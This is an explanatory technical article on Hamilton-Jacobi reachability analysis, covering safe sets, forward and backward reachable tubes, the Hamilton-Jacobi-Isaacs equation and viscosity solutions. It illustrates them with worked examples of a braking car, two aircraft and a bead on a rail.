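# Reachable-set analysis for proving controlled systems safe: Hamilton-Jacobi methods, invariant sets and learned controllers

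## What it means to prove a controlled system safe

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory that works out which states a moving system can reach and which it can avoid. Engineers use it on cars, aircraft, robots and other machines whose motion they can describe with equations, usually to prove that the machine will not collide with something or leave a permitted region. The result is a mathematical proof that covers every motion of the modelled system under every disturbance up to a stated size. It applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, one widely used form, computes the set of dangerous states by solving a partial differential equation. Related methods find regions that a controller can keep the system inside indefinitely, or compute a set that contains every motion a given controller can produce. The controller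 may be a person, a formula or a trained neural network, and the basic definitions are the same in each case.

### The parts of the problem

Two numbers describe a car driving straight at a wall well enough: its distance p from the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards it, in metres per second. Together they make up the *state*, the list of numbers that determines how a system evolves, given its inputs. Distance alone is not enough, since 45 m is ample room at 5 m/s but too little at 20 m/s. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a mobile robot may have free space in front of it and still be unable to avoid a collision because of its speed, its heading or a moving object nearby. For two aircraft at the same altitude, the state can consist of three numbers: two for the position of one aircraft relative to the other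 and one for the difference in heading.

The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. With x for the whole state and x' for its rate of change, the rule has the form

x' = f(x, u, d).

The function f takes the present state and two inputs, and returns a rate of change for each number in the state. The car has two such rates:

p' = −v  and  v' = u + d.

The first equation means that the distance shrinks as fast as the car moves. In the second, u is the *control*, the acceleration that the driver or autopilot chooses, anywhere between −5 m/s² (full braking) and 5 m/s². The *disturbance* d lies between −1 and 1 m/s² and stands for whatever else changes the speed, such as a gust, a slope or slightly weak brakes. The controller cannot choose d and must cope with any value in the range, even if that value changes from moment to moment. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation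 of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) note that a disturbance can also represent parameters the engineer knows only roughly. This is pessimistic, because it lets a fixed but unknown quantity vary over time.

Given a starting state and the values of u and d at every moment, the system follows a path through its possible states, called a *trajectory*. Exactly one such path exists under conditions that most engineering models meet. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) lists these conditions: f is continuous, the inputs come from closed and bounded sets, and the rates of change neither vary too steeply between neighbouring states nor grow faster than in proportion to the size of the state.

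The *failure set* is the forbidden region. One way to describe it is with a function l that is at most 0 inside the region and positive everywhere else. For the car, l(x) = p works, and touching the wall counts as failure. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, two aircraft fail if they come within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. There l could be the horizontal distance between them minus five miles. The *horizon* is the length of time the system has to stay out of the failure set, which may be a few seconds or forever.

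A state is safe if the control can keep l above 0 over the whole horizon against every disturbance within the bounds. The exact definition must also specify how much information about the disturbance is available when choosing the control, and vice versa. Hamilton-Jacobi methods use a value function V that is above 0 at exactly the safe states.

### The car, solved by hand

Suppose first that nothing disturbs the car, so that d = 0, and that the driver brakes fully from speed v. The speed drops by 5 m/s every second and reaches zero after v/5 seconds. Because it drops evenly, the average speed on the way is v/2, and the car covers

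(v/2) × (v/5) = v²/10 metres.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car stops in 4 seconds over 40 m. If d is +1 throughout, it pushes the car towards the wall as hard as the bounds allow, and full braking reduces the speed by only 4 m/s every second. The car then takes v/4 seconds to stop and travels v²/8 metres, which is 5 seconds and 50 m from 20 m/s.

Two inequalities prove this. If the driver brakes fully, v' = −5 + d is at most −4 for every allowed d, so the car stops within v²/8 metres under any disturbance. If d stays at +1, v' = u + 1 is at least −4 whatever the driver does, so the driver cannot stop the car in less than v²/8 metres. Once the car has stopped, the control acts as a reverse gear and outweighs any disturbance, so the driver can keep the car from approaching the wall again. A car moving towards the wall is therefore safe for all time exactly when p is greater than v²/8. If p equals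 v²/8, the car can come to rest just touching the wall, which counts as a failure.

Consider the car at 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, with the brakes fully on.

| Disturbance, held constant | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Outcome from 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | stops with 11.7 m to spare |
| 0 | 5 m/s² | 40 m | stops with 5 m to spare |
| +1 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 50 m | hits the wall after 3.4 s, at 6.3 m/s |

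This car has not failed, because it is still 45 m from the only obstacle, and with an average disturbance it will not fail. But a disturbance within the bounds can force it into the wall, whatever the driver does from now on. At 20 m/s, the car cannot avoid the wall from 33.3 m or less, even with the most helpful disturbance. Between 33.3 m and 50 m the outcome depends on d, and reachability analysis counts that whole range as unsafe.

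Whether the state counts as safe also depends on the horizon. Three seconds into the worst case, the car is still 3 m short of the wall, so an analysis with a 3-second horizon would classify the same state as safe. The result depends even more on the bound for d. If the disturbance could reach D instead of 1, the car would need v²/(2(5 − D)) metres to stop, which is 66.7 m for D = 2, and no distance would be enough once D reached 5. UW CTRL's *HJ reachability*, a University of Washington course text, warns that guarding against the worst value in the set, however unlikely, may be too conservative, while a smaller set reduces robustness.

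The car is an unusually easy case because full braking is always the best control and d = +1 is always the worst disturbance. In even slightly richer problems, the best and worst inputs depend on the state. In *Level Set Methods for Computation in Hybrid Systems*, Mitchell and Tomlin analyze two aircraft that fly on fixed headings and can vary only their speed. The controlled aircraft should fly as slowly as possible when the other is ahead and as fast as possible when it is behind. The worst speed for the other aircraft also switches with their relative position. The calculation therefore has to find the best and worst inputs along with the set.

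### Why simulation cannot supply the proof

Most engineers would begin by simulating the car, which is sensible because a single run that ends in the wall, with a disturbance inside the bounds, proves that the controller is not safe from that starting state. A run that avoids the wall shows only that the controller can handle that one disturbance from that state. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, simulation can check only a single trajectory at a time, and there are infinitely many starting states and infinitely many ways for d to vary from each of them. Limiting d to a few values still leaves too many cases to simulate. If d can take only the values −1, 0 and +1 and can change ten times a second for 5 seconds, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, disturbances to try from one starting state.

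Random sampling avoids the count, but its results depend on how the tester assumes disturbances vary in time. Suppose a tester starts the car 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s with full braking, and draws a new value of d, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, every tenth of a second. The draws mostly cancel out, so the stopping distance averages about 40 m with a standard deviation of about 0.8 m. A crash would be about six standard deviations from the mean, and a million runs would almost certainly produce none. If the tester instead draws d once per run and holds it constant, as on a long slope, the same car with the same brakes and bounds on d crashes whenever d is above about 0.56, which happens in 22 per cent of runs.

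Worst-case analysis does not need that guess. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) contrasted their "guaranteed performance" approach with the usual "on the average" one. They recommended it when engineers can bound the uncertain quantities more easily than they can assign probabilities to them, or when a tolerance must hold with certainty. However, the analysis does not measure how likely a failure is. It classifies a car at 49 m and a car at 34 m as unsafe, even though the first is less likely to crash.

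In the hand calculation, a single inequality, v' ≤ −4, replaced the endless list of runs because it holds for all disturbances at once. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) write in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that most simulation-based approaches fall short, and formal methods are necessary, because the analysis must account for every possible behaviour. Formal methods work with sets of states, and so with whole families of trajectories.

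### Two separate questions

"Is the system safe?" can mean two things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One question is whether a particular controller is safe. The rule that turns each state into an action, u = k(x), is already fixed. Substituting it into the dynamics gives x' = f(x, k(x), d), where the disturbance d is the only free input. The task is to check that no disturbance within the bounds leads to failure.

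The other question is whether any safe controller exists. Here u is still free, and the task is to find the states from which some way of choosing u keeps the system safe under every disturbance.

In the car example, a controller can be unsafe even where a safe one exists. Suppose an autopilot tuned for comfort always brakes at 3 m/s². Against d = +1 it slows the car by only 2 m/s every second, so it needs v²/4 to stop, or 100 m from 20 m/s. At that speed it is safe from 120 m away from the wall but not from 60 m, although full braking would stop the car in 50 m. From 45 m, no safe controller exists. A crash that began at 60 m would therefore be the autopilot's fault, while one that began at 45 m would be due to an earlier mistake that let the car get so close at that speed.

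If a particular controller keeps the system safe, then a safe controller exists, so proving that none exists rules out every controller anyone might build. But a safe controller may exist even when the one being tested is unsafe. A simulated crash therefore shows only that the controller that crashed is unsafe, and a better one might have coped.

The two questions call for different computations. Bansal and colleagues distinguish forward methods, which follow a system's possible futures and check whether any reaches an undesirable state, from backward methods, which work back from the undesirable states to find where a disturbance can cause failure despite the best control. In its Hamilton-Jacobi form, the backward method produces both a set of states and a controller that chooses, at each state, the action that does most to keep the system out of failure. An engineer whose own controller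 is too complicated to analyse, such as a large neural network, can therefore answer the second question without looking inside the network, and then override it whenever the system is about to leave the safe states.

### Where the ideas came from

The second question began as a military one. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954, joined discussions there about how a missile should chase an aircraft. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, each scheme for the missile failed against some manoeuvre of the aircraft, until Isaacs saw that nobody could find the best pursuit without also looking for the best evasion. His report *Games of Pursuit* followed in 1951. In one of its games, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. Isaacs called such contests differential games. According to Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion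 Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, the work went largely unnoticed until Isaacs published a book on it in 1965. The main task in a pursuit game is to separate the starting states where the pursuer can force a capture from those where the evader can always escape. The problem of the car has the same form, with the disturbance as the pursuer and failure as the capture. Bertsekas and Rhodes applied this approach to the control of uncertain systems that move in discrete time steps. They treated "Nature" as an active adversary and worked backwards from the last step to look for a control law that keeps the state inside a "target tube", a prescribed region for each time step. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, then asked when feedback can keep the state in a region forever.

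Jean-Pierre Aubin arrived at a similar problem from economics and biology, where, he argued, prediction has little meaning because nobody knows the future environment or the full dynamics. His viability theory is about when at least one trajectory from each permitted state stays within the constraints. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) explains it without equations. Numerical solutions for nonlinear systems drew on level-set methods, which track a moving boundary on a grid. In 2000 Mitchell and Tomlin computed the unsafe set for their two aircraft on about 63,000 grid points, in just under four minutes on a workstation of the time. Five years later Mitchell and colleagues proved that the solution of one particular Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes the unsafe set, and checked their program against a two-vehicle problem with a known answer. In July 2026 Hirsch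 and colleagues added a condition that the theorem needs. At each state, and for each control, the rates of change that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. Otherwise the theorem can be wrong about states exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. They do not think practitioners need to worry about this, and the car meets the condition because d can take every value from −1 to 1.

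## Forward and backward reachable sets

Checking whether a particular controller is safe requires different sets of states from checking whether any safe controller exists. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, defined eight candidate sets and determined which are suitable for each check. Some look suitable for both but give wrong results for one.

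### Eight sets from three choices

The eight definitions differ in direction, in timing and in what the input does.

A *forward* set contains the states that the system reaches from given initial states, and a *backward* set contains the states from which the system reaches a given target. For a *reach set*, the system must arrive at exactly time t, while for a *reach tube* it may arrive at any time from 0 to t. A *maximal* set or tube includes every state for which at least one input makes this happen, and a *minimal* one includes only the states for which every input does.

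Let x(s) be the state after s seconds when the system starts at x₀ and receives the input signal u, which specifies the input at every moment. S is the given set, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

| | Reach set, at exactly time t | Reach tube, at some time s from 0 to t |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, maximal | all y with ∃u ∃x₀∈S: x(t) = y | all y with ∃u ∃x₀∈S ∃s: x(s) = y |
| Forward, minimal | all y with ∀u ∃x₀∈S: x(t) = y | all y with ∀u ∃x₀∈S ∃s: x(s) = y |
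| Backward, maximal | all x₀ with ∃u: x(t)∈S | all x₀ with ∃u ∃s: x(s)∈S |
| Backward, minimal | all x₀ with ∀u: x(t)∈S | all x₀ with ∀u ∃s: x(s)∈S |

The single input here can be either the control or the disturbance. When the car brakes fully from 20 m/s at 45 m from the wall, the disturbance d is the only input left. After 3 seconds the car is between 3 m and 12 m from the wall and moving at 2 to 8 m/s. The states it can be in then form the maximal forward reach set, and the maximal forward tube adds all the states it can pass through on the way. The minimal forward reach set is empty, because different disturbances lead to different states.

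### When every input has to be safe

With a fixed controller, the system is safe only if no disturbance can take it from the starting set I to the failure set F. An engineer can check this with any of the four maximal constructs. A failure consists of an input, a start in I, a time and a state in F, all on one trajectory. The maximal definitions contain only existential quantifiers (∃), whose order makes no difference, so searching forward from I and backward from F finds the same failures. The system is safe if the forward tube from I does not intersect F, or equivalently if the backward tube from F does not intersect I. Reach sets also work if the engineer checks them at every time up to the horizon, because the maximal tube is their union.

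Mitchell illustrates this with a point that moves to the right at speed 1 and up or down at any speed up to 1, so that x' = (1, u) with u between −1 and 1. It starts somewhere in [0,2]×[0,2], and the forbidden region is [2,4]×[7,8]. The point comes closest to the region if it starts at the top left corner, (0,2), and climbs at full speed. When it passes the region's right edge, it is at (4,6), one unit below the region. If the starting set were [0,2]×[0,4], the same climb from its top left corner would enter the region. All four maximal constructs give the right answer in both cases.

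### When one safe input is enough

Now let the input be the control. The system is unsafe if there is a start from which every control leads to failure:

∃x₀∈I ∀u ∃s: x(s)∈F.

The condition after ∃x₀∈I defines the minimal backward tube of F. A safe control therefore exists from every start in I exactly when I and this tube do not overlap. For a state outside the tube, negating the definition gives ∃u ∀s: x(s)∉F, so some control signal avoids failure throughout. This signal can depend on the starting state.

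The other minimal constructs can give wrong answers. A backward reach set leaves out any failure that is over by time t. The car is an example, because its equations contain no wall, so it can drive through and back out again. Suppose d stays at its worst value, +1, and u stays at its best, −5. A car that starts p metres from the wall at 20 m/s is p − 20t + 2t² metres from it after t seconds, so it is at or beyond the wall at that moment if p is at most 20t − 2t².

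| Time t | Starting distances in the reach set at t | Starting distances in the tube up to t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | up to 42 m | up to 42 m |
| 5 s | up to 50 m | up to 50 m |
| 7 s | up to 42 m | up to 50 m |
| 10 s | none in front of the wall | up to 50 m |

A backward reachable set computed for exactly 10 seconds omits a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s, because in the model the car could pass through the wall and reverse out by then. A backward tube includes the car because it counts collisions at any time up to 10 seconds. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, therefore identify the minimal backward tube as the set of interest for safety.

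Checking the reach set at every time up to the horizon would correct the error for the car, but not in general. In another of Mitchell's examples, a point on a line follows x' = b − 2, with b between −1 and 1, so it always moves left at a speed between 1 and 3. The failure set is [−1, 0]. A point that starts at 1 must cross this set, but 1 belongs to none of the minimal backward reach sets, because at time t the point can be anywhere from 1 − 3t to 1 − t, and some part of that range always lies outside [−1, 0]. A slow approach keeps the point out of the failure set at early times and a fast crossing keeps it out at later ones, but no single input does both. Checking the reach sets establishes only that for each time s some input u keeps the point out at that time (∀s ∃u), while safety requires one input that keeps it out at every time (∃u ∀s).

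### Why the forward tube fails

The minimal forward tube gets a different pair of quantifiers in the wrong order. It overlaps the failure set when

∃y∈F ∀u ∃x₀∈I ∃s: x(s) = y,

whereas the system is unsafe when

∃x₀∈I ∀u ∃y∈F ∃s: x(s) = y.

In the forward version, the point of failure comes before the input and the start comes after it. The right order is the reverse.

Mitchell shows the effect with the same moving point, x' = (1, u), and two sizes of starting set and obstacle. The starting set is either [0,2]×[−2,2] (narrow) or [0,2]×[−4,4] (wide), and the obstacle is either [5,7]×[−2,2] (narrow) or [5,7]×[−4,4] (wide). The hardest start is (2,0), which is level with the middle of the obstacle and as close to the obstacle as either starting set allows. From there the point takes 3 seconds to reach the front of the obstacle and can move 3 units sideways in that time. This is enough to clear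 the narrow obstacle, whose edge is 2 units from the middle, but not the wide one, whose edge is 4 units away. The width of the starting set makes no difference, since both sets contain (2,0).

The minimal forward tube tapers to the right from the starting set because the input can move the point up or down by one unit each second. Its tip is at (4,0) for the narrow start and (6,0) for the wide one. The minimal backward tube tapers to the left from the obstacle, with its tip at (3,0) for the narrow obstacle and (1,0) for the wide one.

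| Start | Obstacle | Can the control avoid it from every start? | Forward tube and obstacle | Backward tube and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | narrow | yes | no overlap | no overlap |
| wide | narrow | yes | overlap (wrong) | no overlap |
| narrow | wide | no | no overlap (wrong) | overlap |
| wide | wide | no | overlap | overlap |

The error with the narrow start and the wide obstacle is the dangerous one. If u = +1 throughout, every trajectory from the narrow start is at height 1 or more when it reaches the front of the obstacle, so none of them hits the point (5,0) there. A similar choice of control avoids any other single point of the obstacle, so the tube misses the obstacle. But with u = +1, the trajectory from (2,0) reaches (5,3), which is also in the obstacle.

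With the wide start and the narrow obstacle, the error is a false alarm. For every u, some trajectory from the wide start reaches (5,0). For u = +1, that trajectory starts at (2,−3). Applying u = −1 from that start would have taken the system well below the obstacle, but the forward definition applies the same input to all starts.

Mitchell concludes that the minimal forward constructs provide no information about whether a safe input exists. In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) later found a more limited use for the minimal forward tube. They proved that if the infinite-horizon tube has a smooth boundary, it is the smallest set around the starting states in which the control can keep the system for ever. If the boundary has a corner, trajectories can leave there. Mitchell's tubes have such a corner at the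 tip, and a trajectory still inside the tube when it reaches the tip must leave there.

### Adding the disturbance, and a warning about names

A real safety problem has both inputs, and the *backward reachable tube* is then minimal with respect to the control and maximal with respect to the disturbance. It contains every x₀ for which

∃γ ∀u ∃s: x(s)∈F,

where γ is a *non-anticipative strategy* for the disturbance. Such a strategy chooses d at each moment from what the control has done up to and including that moment, but not from what it will do later. Bansal and colleagues explain that nobody need believe that a gust of wind reacts to the brakes. The definition gives the disturbance this advantage because, among all the disturbances that could occur, one will turn out to be the worst for the control that was chosen. The *safe set* is everything outside the tube. The next section computes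 both from the value function V.

Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, instead use the order ∀u ∃d, which lets the disturbance respond to the whole control signal, including its future. Their tube is therefore at least as large as the one from the other definition. For the car, the two definitions agree because d = +1 is the worst disturbance whatever the driver does.

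They also found that "minimal" and "maximal" were used with conflicting meanings, and named their own sets after the order of the quantifiers. Other terms vary too, so the quantifiers in a definition are more reliable than the name. In *Steering with Contingencies* (2026), a "set" covers arrival at any time up to the deadline, which most authors would call a tube. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a "backward reachable set" contains the states that reach the target under one particular neural network, while earlier work used the term for any admissible control.

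The definition also determines whether a computed set may be too large or too small. For a failure set, Wetzlinger and Althoff require an *outer approximation* of the backward tube, one that contains the true tube. Some safe states are then labelled unsafe, but no unsafe state is labelled safe. For a goal set, they require an *inner approximation*, which lies inside the true set, so that the control can reach the goal from every state in it. Inner approximations are usually harder to compute, according to *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026).

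### The numerical cost of going backward

A program can compute a backward set by reversing time, replacing x' = f with x' = −f and following trajectories out of the failure set. Mitchell proves that this gives the right sets as long as the reversed trajectories exist and are unique. However, numerical errors also follow the reversed dynamics. In strongly contracting systems, neighbouring trajectories quickly draw together in forward time, so these errors grow quickly when time is reversed.

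Under x' = −10x, two states that start one unit apart are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart after 2 seconds, so a forward computation nearly eliminates an early error. In a backward computation, an error of 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the final state becomes one unit in the starting state. More generally, a small error ε changes according to ε' = Jε, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of f with respect to the state. Eigenvalues of J with large negative real parts make errors shrink. Reversing time changes the sign of these eigenvalues, so the errors grow at the same rate.

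Mitchell's example from engineering is a toggle circuit, which produces an output signal with twice the period of its input. Earlier work had used forward reachability to show that the circuit functions correctly and that a chain of such circuits can serve as a counter. Mitchell estimated from the eigenvalues in a simulation that a backward computation over a similar length of time could multiply errors by e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. Sudden jumps in the state can also amplify backward errors. When a block rocks from one edge to the other, these errors grow by a factor of 1.25 at each change of edge if the block is stiff, but by a factor of 1,000 if it is soft enough to settle after one or two rocks.

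Using a different algorithm, such as a forward algorithm on the reversed system, does not help because the sensitivity is a property of the backward set itself. The effect is negligible for the car because its trajectories do not contract. An error of 0.01 m/s in the speed shifts the position by 5 cm over 5 seconds in either direction of time.

### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

Most machines have to get somewhere as well as stay out of trouble. If the target of a backward tube is a goal, the control and the disturbance swap roles, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) sets out: the control now tries to enter the target and the disturbance tries to prevent it. Adding a failure set F to the goal G gives the *reach-avoid set*. A state x₀ belongs to it if, for every disturbance strategy,

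∃u ∃s: x(s)∈G, and x(r)∉F for every r from 0 to s.

*Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) treats arrival at any time before the deadline and arrival exactly at the deadline as separate problems. It applies the theory to aircraft that must pass through "target windows", regions of space with assigned time slots, while avoiding each other in wind. Its definition lets the control react to the disturbance. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows that letting the disturbance react to the control instead is more cautious, because it can only shrink the reach-avoid set or leave it unchanged.

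Fisac and colleagues also point out that the definition places no condition on what happens after the system reaches the goal. Suppose the car's goal is to come within 10 m of the wall at any speed. From 45 m at 20 m/s it can certainly do that before touching the wall, so the state belongs to the reach-avoid set. A disturbance can still force a crash afterwards. Fisac and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to forbid failure over the whole horizon, but do not pursue it. Another is to choose a goal that is itself safe. For the car, this could be the states within 10 m of the wall where p is greater than v²/8, from which it can still stop.

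## The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the safe set

Each state is either inside the backward reachable tube or outside it. This yes-or-no property is hard to compute directly because it has no derivative to indicate how close a state is to the edge or which way to steer. Hamilton-Jacobi methods replace it with a number for each state. Bansal and colleagues describe this as turning a "game of kind", whose only outcome is which side wins, into a "game of degree", which ends with a score.

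The score of a trajectory is the lowest value that l takes along it. It is above 0 if the trajectory stays out of the failure set and at most 0 if the trajectory enters. The value function V is the score that results when the control does its best to raise it and the disturbance does its best to lower it. For a state x at time t, with a horizon that ends at time T,

V(x, t) = inf_γ sup_u min_{t ≤ s ≤ T} l(x(s)),

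where γ is a non-anticipative strategy for the disturbance. The symbols inf and sup stand for the lowest and highest values, including values that the players can approach but not quite attain.

For the car, l is the distance p, so V is the car's smallest distance from the wall, in metres. Replacing l with 2p would double V but not change its sign, so the safe set would stay the same.

V is a more useful score than the time until failure, which, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, is the same constant for every state outside the tube. At 20 m/s, the time until failure would be the same for a car 51 m from the wall, which can stop with one metre to spare, and a car 500 m away. It can also jump at the edge of the tube, which makes the edge hard to compute accurately, whereas V is continuous.

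### Deriving the equation

Split the remaining time into a short first stretch of length δ and the rest. The lowest l over the whole period is the lower of two numbers: the lowest l during the first stretch and the lowest l afterwards. If both sides go on playing their best, the second number is V at the state the system has reached by then. So

V(x, t) = inf_γ sup_u min{ min_{t ≤ s ≤ t+δ} l(x(s)), V(x(t+δ), t+δ) }.

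This is the *dynamic programming principle*. It reduces a problem about entire trajectories to one about a single short step, provided V is already known at the end of the step.

When δ is very small, l hardly changes during the step, so the first number is close to l(x). The second is approximately

V + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d)).

The gradient ∇V lists the rates at which V changes with each state variable, and ∇V·f is the rate at which the system's motion changes V. Over such a short step, a strategy amounts to picking d after seeing u, which gives

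V = min{ l, V + δ(∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f) }.

Now subtract V from both sides. Dividing the second term by the positive number δ does not affect whether the minimum is zero, so δ drops out. The result is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* for the safe set:

min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H(x, ∇V) = max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d).

The function H is the *Hamiltonian*, the rate at which the motion changes V when both inputs are chosen optimally. At time T no time is left, so the score is the current value of l. The equation then determines V backward in time from this condition.

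Neither term in the minimum can be negative, and at least one must be zero. The first, l − V, cannot be negative because V is the lowest value of l over the remaining time, including the present. If l − V is positive, l will reach its lowest value later, and ∂V/∂t + H must be zero, which means that V stays constant along the trajectory when both sides play optimally. If l − V is zero, l is already at its lowest value, and ∂V/∂t + H can be positive.

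*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) notes that the dynamics appear only in H. Changing the car's brakes alters H, and moving the wall alters l.

### Who sees whose input

In H, the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, so the disturbance responds to a control that is already fixed. Mitchell and colleagues considered several alternatives. If both sides committed to their whole input signals in advance, the analysis would ignore the controller's ability to react. If the disturbance could depend on the control's future inputs, it would be unrealistically strong. State feedback, in which each side's input can depend on the current state but not on the other's current input, is the most realistic arrangement but is difficult to express as an equation. A non-anticipative strategy lets the disturbance depend on everything it could under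 state feedback, plus the control's current input.

*Escaping two moving sensing disks* (2026), which studies a pursuit game, describes this kind of advantage as an idealization. In a safety analysis, the idealization is conservative. The value with non-anticipative strategies is never higher than the value with state feedback, so the computed tube contains every state that is unsafe under state feedback and may also contain some that are safe.

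The difference can be large when the effect of one input depends on the other. Suppose that a point on a line follows

x' = (u − d)² − ½,

with u and d both between −1 and 1, and that it fails when x is at most 0. If the disturbance sees u first, it can copy it, and x falls by ½ every second. From x = 1, the point fails after 2 seconds. If the control sees d first, it can always choose a value at least 1 away from d, and x rises by at least ½ every second. A real disturbance that happened to match the control at every moment would be a remarkable coincidence, but the analysis guards against it.

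For many machines, the order of max and min makes no difference. CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs* describe *separable* dynamics, in which one part of f depends on the control and another on the disturbance. The best u and the worst d can then be found independently of each other. The car's dynamics are separable because u and d add. More generally, *HJ-Gauss* (2026) states that if both orders give the same Hamiltonian, both versions of the game have the same value.

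### The value function of the car

Let τ = T − t be the time left. For a car that is moving towards the wall or standing still, so that v is at least 0, the worst case is full braking against d = +1. After s seconds the distance is p − vs + 2s², which is lowest when the car stops, at s = v/4. If the horizon ends before that, the lowest distance is the one at the end. Therefore

V = p − v²/8 if v ≤ 4τ, and V = p − vτ + 2τ² if v > 4τ.

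From 45 m at 20 m/s, the value depends on the time left as follows.

| Time left, τ | V | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 27 m | safe |
| 2 s | 13 m | safe |
| 3 s | 3 m | safe |
| 4 s | −3 m | unsafe |
| 5 s or more | −5 m | unsafe |

The value never rises as τ grows, because extending the period can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. After 5 seconds the value stops changing. Its final value of −5 m means that the car would stop 5 m beyond the wall if the wall were not solid.

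To check the first branch, note that V = p − v²/8 does not depend on time, so ∂V/∂t = 0. Its gradient has the components 1 for p and −v/4 for v. Since p' = −v and v' = u + d,

∇V·f = −v − (v/4)(u + d).

The control maximizes this with u = −5, and the disturbance minimizes it with d = +1. Then u + d = −4, and H = −v + v = 0. The other term, l − V, equals v²/8, which is never negative, so the minimum of the two terms is 0, as the equation requires.

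In the second branch, V depends on time. As t increases, τ decreases at the same rate, so ∂V/∂t = v − 4τ. The gradient is (1, −τ), and the same two inputs give H = −v + 4τ, so ∂V/∂t + H = 0. The first term is l − V = τ(v − 2τ), which is not negative because v is greater than 4τ. At τ = 0 the formula gives V = p, which is the condition at time T.

The branches meet at v = 4τ, where both give V = p − 2τ². Their derivatives also agree there, so the solution is smooth. The remaining case is a car already moving away from the wall, with v < 0. Its distance need never fall below the present value, so V = p and l − V = 0. The second term is −v, which is positive.

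### Steering by the gradient

Solving the equation also produces a controller. At each state, the best control is the u that attains the maximum in H:

u*(x, t) = the u that maximizes min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d).

The controller needs only the current state, the time and the gradient of V at that state and time. Fisac and colleagues note that the minimax calculation inside H already finds the optimal inputs, so no separate search is needed.

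The best control is usually an extreme value. In most vehicle models, f is a straight-line function of u, so ∇V·f is too, and its maximum over an interval is at one of the ends. The sign of u's coefficient in ∇V·f determines which end. For the approaching car this coefficient is −v/4 or −τ, and both are negative whenever the car is moving and has time left. The best control is therefore the lowest available, −5, even when the wall is far away.

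CMU Intent Lab works through an example with two vehicles that can each steer and accelerate. The five state variables are the position of one vehicle relative to the other (x, y), the difference in heading, and the two speeds. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the components of ∇V for x, y and the heading difference, the factor multiplying the controlled vehicle's turn rate is p₁y − p₂x − p₃. Under the sign convention used here, the vehicle should turn at its highest rate when this factor is positive and at its lowest rate, which may mean turning as hard as possible the other way, when it is negative. When the factor is zero, the turn rate has no immediate effect on V.

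The change in V along a trajectory shows how much an action reduces safety. Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s with plenty of time left, so that V = 10 m. The table compares three episodes, each lasting a few seconds, with different braking and disturbances.

| Braking and disturbance for one second | Distance | Speed | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s², d = +1 | 42 m | 16 m/s | 10 m |
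| 5 m/s², d = 0 | 42.5 m | 15 m/s | 14.4 m |
| 3 m/s², d = +1 | 41 m | 18 m/s | 0.5 m |

Full braking preserves the margin against the worst disturbance and increases it against a milder one. The comfortable autopilot, which brakes at 3 m/s², uses up nearly all of the margin in one second.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has derivatives, but often it does not have them everywhere. Consider a bead on a rail that runs from x = −1 to x = 1, in metres. The bead has no control, and the wind can push it either way at up to 1 m/s. It fails when it reaches an end, so let l = 1 − x², which is a smooth curve. The worst wind pushes the bead towards the nearer end, and until it gets there

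V = 1 − (|x| + τ)².

For any τ above 0, this function has a sharp peak at x = 0, where the slope jumps from 2τ to −2τ. Moving in either direction from the centre is equally bad. Kinks typically form where the best or worst input switches.

If we ignore the kinks and require the equation to hold only where V is differentiable, we let in false solutions. Take the time M(x) that the wind needs to push the bead off the rail. It satisfies |M′| = 1, because each metre takes one second, and M = 0 at both ends. No function that is differentiable everywhere can meet both conditions, because a smooth curve that starts and finishes at 0 must have slope 0 somewhere in between. The correct solution is M = 1 − |x|. But a zigzag that rises from 0 to ½ at x = −½, falls to 0 at the centre, and repeats this on the other half also has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its three corners. It wrongly gives a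 time of 0 for a bead in the middle of the rail. *A viscosity approach to degenerate complex Monge-Ampère equations* (2014) uses this equation as its simplest example and identifies 1 − |x| as the only *viscosity solution*.

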